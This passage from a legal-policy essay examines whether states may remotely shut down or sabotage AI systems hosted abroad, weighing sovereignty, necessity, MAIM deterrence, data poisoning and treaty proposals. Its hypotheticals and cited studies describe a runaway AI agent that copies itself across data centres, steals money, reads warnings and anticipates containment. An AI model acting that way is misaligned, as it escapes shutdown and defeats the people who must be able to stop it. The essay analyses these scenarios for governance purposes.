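The strongest support for this reading comes from people who argued for freedom of action. Ney conceded that practice and *opinio juris* were "presently not settled". Corn and Taylor wrote that the legal consequences of sovereignty "are not fully formed in this area" and that states would have to settle the question through practice. If the law was unsettled, their confident advice that a state needs no consent to act against terrorists' accounts either described what they hoped the law would become or depended entirely on the presumption of freedom.

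This reading is convincing as an answer to whether the operations have created a new customary right. The operations are too few and too different, and no acting state has asked others to accept such a right for a particular operation. New Zealand's statement and Britain's speeches are *opinio juris* for a permissive view, but the African Union's statement is *opinio juris* against it. Custom needs general acceptance, and these states openly disagree.

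But it does not settle whether a government may act in a future case. If no special rule exists for remote operations, a general rule has to decide, and even the cautious reader must choose whether to start from the acting state's freedom or from the host state's exclusive authority over its territory.

### Reading one silence two ways

Suppose someone walks across a farmer's field and the farmer says nothing. His silence neither gives the walker a right of way nor proves that the law forbids walking there. To tell whether the walk was legal, one has to know whether there is a law of trespass and whether it covers open fields.

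Likewise, a host state's silence can fail to prove either a ban or a permission. A lawyer is inconsistent only if he demands explicit statements as proof of the other side's rule but accepts silence as proof of his own. Ney mostly avoided this, because he used silence to deny that a ban had been established and did not claim that the silent states had agreed to anything. Someone who cites the lack of protests over Emotet as consent to foreign police operations does make this mistake.

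The two sides also often cite the silence of different states. Ney relied on states that suffered intrusions and did not object, while his opponents rely on states that carried out intrusions and did not defend them. Neither Germany's public silence after 2016 nor American silence about the German server suggests much about what the silent government thinks the law is.

The remaining dispute is about the starting point, and both sides take theirs from the same page of the *Lotus* judgment. Corn and Taylor quote its statement that restrictions on states cannot be presumed. Terry quotes its statement that, unless some rule permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form" on another's territory. The two statements do not conflict, because the judgment treats this prohibition as the foremost limit on the freedom that states otherwise have.

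That gives Terry the better starting point whenever a remote operation counts as an exercise of power inside the host state. The main question is whether it does. When a removal command sent from Paris changes a computer in Peru, it seems artificial to say that this happens only in France, particularly if the computer's owner would object to what the command does. Still, Britain rejects the conclusion, and the states that want a threshold of harm accept it only in part.

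The law is clearest for operations that do serious damage. States in both the middle and the strict groups would regard the remote destruction of a server as a violation of sovereignty, and Britain would often reach a similar result by treating it as a use of force or coercive intervention. The acting state would need consent or a recognised excuse. The law is unsettled for a brief, harmless intrusion. More states now say such an intrusion is unlawful than say it is allowed, but several of the states most able to carry one out have not said it is unlawful.

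## What the record means for action against a foreign AI host

A government that wanted to stop an AI system abroad would probably prefer to shut it down remotely without breaking any machinery. Operations of this kind are close to the area where states disagree most about the law. No state in the table acted against an AI system because of what the system might do, so a lawyer has to argue by analogy with the cases there. An AI host may be in a commercial data centre in a friendly country, next to machines that banks or hospitals rent, while copies of the same system run elsewhere, and none of the earlier cases combines all these features.

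| Feature of the AI host | Nearest case | Where the resemblance ends |
|---|---|---|
| Rented machines in a friendly country | Glowing Symphony | The United States was already at war with the group that rented them |
| Lawful tenants in the same building | The 2026 strikes on Amazon and Yandex | The attackers used drones in wartime |
| Copies on many machines | Retadup and Emotet | The malware took orders from servers that police had seized |
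| A rival government's own project | Stuxnet | The worm attacked a uranium plant, not a commercial service |
| A private operator abroad | Internet Research Agency | The company was deliberately interfering in American politics |
| Dependence on outside electricity | Caracas | The blackout was part of an armed raid |

The police clean-ups look like the most useful precedent, but the owners of the infected computers never wanted Emotet. An AI system on a rented cluster usually has an operator who pays to run it and may insist that it is harmless. A government that ignored the removal of malware from its citizens' computers might still protest if foreign officials switched off a local company's main product. The malware precedent fits better if the system has spread to machines whose owners never agreed to run it.

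Closing one cluster may achieve little if the AI has copied itself elsewhere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how an uncontrolled AI agent might place copies of itself in scattered data centres and steal money to pay for larger projects. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls it fairly straightforward to shut down a system confined to data centres, but the authorities would first have to find the hardware it was running on. Unlike Emotet, an AI agent need not take orders from any server that police can seize. The acting state might have to enter machines in several countries at once, as the Pentagon planned to do in 2016, and each host government could have its own legal complaint.

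### Sabotage of a rival's AI programme

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen argued in a 2024 article for the Lieber Institute that sabotaging a rival's AI can be lawful. They considered whether the United States could slow Chinese AI research by data poisoning, or corrupting the data a model learns from. They thought this was unlikely to be a use of force, but that it might be unlawful intervention if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. They found no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, so a carefully limited operation might break no rule. They said they were not advocating such operations.

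They also considered it extremely unlikely that China's AI development would amount to an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defence. In most cases the research would not be unlawful intervention either, so there would be no breach to justify countermeasures. The article summarises a longer chapter, *"Attacking" Big Data* (Corn and Jensen, 2023), which also discusses sovereignty and necessity.

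Corn and Jensen point out that states have long sabotaged one another in peacetime. In 1916, for example, German agents blew up a depot of war supplies in New York harbour. But sabotage that no government defends as lawful is poor evidence of a right to commit it. Their conclusion also depends on sovereignty not being a separate rule, and the chapter appeared before the African Union declared all unauthorised access unlawful. Their reasoning about data is also hard to apply to a shutdown, because a shutdown deprives a cluster of its function, and some states in the middle group would treat that loss as a violation.

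The acting state's purpose also matters. An operation to slow a rival's national AI programme comes close to coercion on Suella Braverman's reading, because it takes away some of a government's control over its own economy. Stopping a runaway system that the host government would also like to stop takes away much less of that control. An emergency shutdown may therefore be easier to defend than sabotage for strategic advantage, even if it does more visible damage.

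*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) considers data poisoning from the victim's side and argues that states which kept the law loose to protect their own operations now lack legal protection for their AI infrastructure. A thief can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without affecting the computers that hold them. Poisoned data may do no visible harm for months or years, and researchers have shown that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major models for as little as $60. Neither copying nor poisoning fits easily within a rule that requires harmful effects, or within Britain's ban on coercive intervention. If the act is not a breach of international law, the victim cannot take countermeasures and must rely on lawful pressure such as sanctions, or on a contested plea of necessity.

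Together, the two arguments create a problem for the United States, because if it may poison Chinese training data, China may poison American data on the same terms. Kurosaki concludes that the United States can no longer put off deciding whether to adopt the strict view of sovereignty, though he does not say it must adopt it. As evidence of the tension, he cites American export controls on model weights, which the government rescinded in May 2025, and the Pax Silica declaration, in which 24 signatories promised to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". He reads these as implicit claims that stealing or corrupting AI is wrongful. This reading goes a little far, because a government can call an asset vital without believing that international law protects it, and Kurosaki himself accepts that domestic legislation is not *opinio juris*.

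The gap he describes is smaller for the operations considered here. He is concerned with theft and poisoning, which leave the victim's computers running, whereas a disabled cluster has clearly stopped working. A country in the middle group could therefore complain about a serious shutdown, although Britain would have to show force or coercion. But a state that defends its own shutdowns by denying that any rule applies also gives up part of this protection.

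### Threats of sabotage as deterrence

Some strategists expect sabotage to become a standing threat between AI powers. Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. Each power would threaten to wreck the other's project, and these threats would hold both back. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

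Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that starts with spying and covert sabotage, such as making chips fail more often. The next step is open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, followed by missile strikes and, at the top, threats against targets unrelated to AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says each side's readiness to sabotage should be "common knowledge", so that nobody misreads an attack. Yet it also recommends more cyberattacks, partly because some leave few signs and cause "minimal diplomatic fallout". Training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, so an attack on one can go unnoticed. But a victim that blames a bug learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate, just as Iran learned nothing while it thought its centrifuges were breaking on their own.

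Critics doubt that either side could see enough of the other's work to make such threats sensibly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which counts Stuxnet among the precedents, says stability requires good visibility. Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are incomplete guides to progress, because better algorithms matter too. Senior American policymakers said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. A government could mistake a cloud-computing project for a race to superintelligence and sabotage it, or miss a real breakthrough. More spying would reduce both risks, but a rival might see the spying itself as hostile.

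Others doubt that sabotage would succeed or stay limited. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, noted that the victim can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. They added that the saboteur may be the one deterred, because the United States suggested in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found the red lines unclear and questioned whether the threats were credible. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

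Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also argued that deterrence needs neither attribution nor exact red lines. A government may hold back because it expects sabotage, even if it doesn't know who would carry it out. Vague threats can also work. The United States has never said which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. They did name one red line, a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. In most projections, they wrote, such a fleet would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

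The reply is good on red lines but weaker on escalation. A race may be dangerous even without threats of sabotage, but that does not show that the threats would make it safer. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that agreed ladders of escalation and inspections would make the threats more predictable. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that the scheme works only if governments already believe that going ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation. Unexplained accidents could hardly convince them of that risk.

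Deterrence needs a threat that the rival hears and believes, but the threat need not be public. Carson and Yarhi-Milo, in *Covert Communication*, cite Richard Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia as a sign that leaders have used covert action to convey intentions and coerce opponents. A government could also announce that it is prepared to sabotage dangerous projects, yet never admit to a particular act. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly proposes deterring attacks on American AI with a detailed, largely classified policy and a deliberately less specific public posture.

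This approach might restrain a rival, but it would do little to clarify the law. Other governments would know sabotage was possible, but not under what conditions or on what legal basis. If the threat included missiles, it might itself break the UN Charter's ban on threats of force. Hendrycks and Khoja call the threat of sabotage self-defence and say that states can consider a bid for dominance through superintelligence an act of war. As a legal claim, this would stretch self-defence far beyond armed attack. Even Corn and Jensen, who favour freedom of action, did not think China's AI development gave the United States such a right.

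Some critics prefer pledges to threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, and that each make its AI industry harder to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. A public promise of restraint could help shape customary international law if the governments said that the law required such restraint.

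Neither threats nor pledges help much once an AI system has escaped by accident, because its operator never chose to defy anyone and there may be no hostile government to deter. A state that shuts such a system down has to decide what to tell the country where it was running.

### One shutdown, five explanations

Suppose a company in State B rents a cluster in a local commercial data centre and runs an AI agent on it. The agent begins copying itself to other servers, some in State A, and the company can no longer stop it. Military hackers from State A enter the cluster and lock it. Other tenants, including a hospital laboratory, lose service for two days, but no hardware breaks. State B is a friendly country with competent police, and State A did not warn it.

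A few years later, State C wants to silence an AI service that exiled journalists run from State B. The service is harmless and gives accurate answers about State C's government. How easily State C can use the earlier case to justify doing so depends on what State A said.

If State A says nothing, State B sees only a cluster that has stopped working. Its officials may suspect a fault, criminals or the AI agent itself. The data centre's engineers may well repair the cluster and switch the agent back on, so silence could defeat the purpose of the operation. An unknown and unexplained shutdown would set almost no legal precedent, so State C gains no legal argument from it. If the story leaks, however, State C gains a method to copy, and State A can hardly demand that State C explain a similar operation when it never explained its own.

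A hint would tell State B a little more. State A's defence minister might say at a press conference that the runaway agent had "met some very talented people". State B could then guess who was responsible, but not what they had done, whether they were still inside the data centre or why they thought they could enter. State B's silence might matter slightly more in that case, though it would still have no claim to accept. State B might also stay quiet because it feared escalation. A review of Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars* from the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF describes how even enemies sometimes treat covert interventions as "open secrets" for that reason. State C could make almost the same remark about the journalists' service, which would frighten other exiles without committing State C to any reason that somebody could check.

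If State A openly acknowledged its action, the data centre would know to leave the cluster off, and both governments could look for the remaining copies. If State A explained only that the agent was dangerous, its action would be clear state practice, but other states could not tell whether it had relied on secret consent, an emergency or a belief that it needed no consent. The political precedent would be much wider than the legal one, because "we disabled a dangerous AI system" includes no test of danger. State C could use the same sentence about the journalists' service, say that the service spreads extremism, and point out that State A never named a rule either.

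By pleading necessity, State A would concede that its entry needed an excuse, and State B could test the plea. State A would have to show, for example, that the agent was about to cut off its electricity. State B would surely ask why nobody had made contact before the entry. State A might answer that the agent was making new copies every few minutes and could read the company's messages. State B could then ask what closing one cluster had achieved if copies were still running in six other countries, and whether State A had helped to cause the danger, perhaps by funding the model's development. Even a successful plea would not settle who should pay for the laboratory's losses.

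State A would not welcome these questions, but they would make the precedent harder to abuse. State C would have to explain which essential interest the journalists' service endangered and why it could not protect that interest in any other way. It might claim that its government's survival was at stake, but other states could compare that claim with State A's evidence and reject it. The plea's strength also depends on the AI system. Kurosaki thinks it ill-suited to hidden tampering whose effects may never appear, and it would be nearly as weak against a rival's training run that might become dangerous next year. It would be much stronger against an agent that is already spreading.

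State A's last option is to say that it broke no rule, because it used no force and did not coerce State B. This would be the easiest statement to defend without revealing intelligence, since State A would not have to prove an emergency or even describe the agent. But State B would learn that State A considers itself free to enter again for other reasons. Britain might agree with the claim, while members of the African Union would have good reason to object before it gained support. If most other governments knew of the claim and said nothing, their silence could help weaken the protection of everybody's computers.

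This explanation would be the most useful to State C, which would have to keep its operation small but would not have to allege any danger. It could lock the journalists out for a week and quote State A's statement. State A could still argue that censoring a service in another country is coercive or violates human rights, but it could not easily object to the intrusion itself. It would have the same difficulty if State C entered data centres in State A. A careful lawyer might advise State A to say that it broke no rule and to plead necessity in case it was wrong. That would protect State A's position, but State C would quote the claim that no rule was broken and leave out the plea of necessity.

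### Ways to keep the precedent narrow

Asking the host government first would do most to limit the precedent, because consent to one shutdown creates no general right to carry out others. The host might also shut the system down itself. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), South Korean law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown of an AI system to prevent imminent harm to life or limb. But South Korea has no dedicated institution to use that power, so it might not work in a real emergency. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility for stopping systems more fully than any other national law in the study.

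Notifying the foreign government carries a risk that did not arise in 2016. The Pentagon feared that a leak would warn Islamic State, but an AI agent with access to its operator's email might read the warning directly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) expects a sophisticated rogue system to anticipate attempts to contain it and prepare against them. The paper recommends negotiating protocols in advance and coordinating simultaneous shutdowns in several countries. A request might take minutes over a secure line to a named official, but without those arrangements, an agent that copies itself quickly could escape before the foreign ministry found the right person.

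The host may also refuse a request for permission, and acting after a refusal is harder to defend than acting without having asked. Governments may therefore be tempted to notify the host at the last moment instead. If they do, they should at least say whether they are giving notice out of courtesy or because they believe the law requires it. The United States left that unclear in 2016.

A government may not need to break into a foreign data centre if one of its own companies runs it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of total investment, and for 56 per cent among projects with reported AI uses. The figures are rough, because more than half of the projects had no identified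 operator and information about China was scarce. The US government could try to order one of these companies to cut off a customer, which would be fast and fairly discreet, though the host government might resent an American order that took effect on its territory. Few other governments have this option on a similar scale.

An acting state could also declare that its case was exceptional. This is quick and need not reveal any methods, but other states can ignore it. When the United States recognised Kosovo's independence in 2008, it called the case special and said it was not a precedent. Russia cited Kosovo anyway when it annexed Crimea six years later. The declaration would be more useful if it listed the facts that made the case exceptional: the agent was copying itself, its operator had lost control, the host could not act in time and the lock expired after two days. State C could not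 truthfully claim the same facts in the journalists' case.

Reporting after the operation would not slow it down. State A could write to the Security Council within a few days, setting out the rule it relied on, the evidence of danger, the alternatives it considered and the effects on other tenants. It would not have to explain how its hackers got in. The evidence about the agent might be harder to publish, particularly if it came from an informant in the company, but State A could show it privately to State B. The main weakness of reporting afterwards is that the government may never do it, so a government that is serious about reporting should set itself a deadline before it acts.

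A treaty could authorise action in advance. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest AI training runs and monitor smaller ones. If credible evidence showed that somebody was developing or about to develop superintelligence in breach of the ban, a member could take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. These would have to be necessary and proportionate, and members would have to try measures such as sanctions first unless time was short.

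The draft sensibly allows for secrecy by requiring the acting state to publish a statement either at the start or "as soon as security permits". In it, the state must explain its purpose, identify the activities and assets it is targeting, and promise to stop once stated conditions are met. The treaty's Executive Council then reviews the action. However, the draft sets no deadline for the statement, so a government could delay it indefinitely on security grounds.

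Among members, the treaty would largely solve the problem of precedent, because each would have agreed in advance that sabotage might take place on its territory. It would also save time, since a member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify it. Scher and colleagues hope that this is fast enough for others to wait before they act. But their draft also authorises action against states that never joined, and a treaty cannot waive the rights of non-members. There the draft invokes self-defence under Article 51 and asserts that AI may require pre-emptive action. A large coalition that adopted this wording would endorse a far broader right of self-defence than a plea of necessity over one runaway agent would imply.

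Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents for such actions. But no state has claimed a legal right to carry out Stuxnet. The draft might also not cover the agent in the example. It authorises action against the development or deployment of superintelligence, and a fairly limited system could still spread and do serious harm.

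The paper concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts that a treaty would suit AI, arguing that it is a general-purpose technology and not a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) reports similar doubts among some of its expert contributors. *Treaty-Following AI* adds that monitoring compliance could expose sensitive information.

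These objections are much weaker against a modest emergency agreement. Two governments could agree to staff a secure line at all hours and name the officials who may approve a shutdown. They could also consent in advance to a temporary remote lock on any cluster from which an AI system is demonstrably spreading, as long as the acting state reports to the host within a day. Nobody would have to count chips or reveal how a model was trained. The PlugX clean-up is an encouraging precedent, but the countries with the most infections stayed out of it. Similarly, the governments least willing to join an emergency agreement might be those whose data centres most worry their neighbours.
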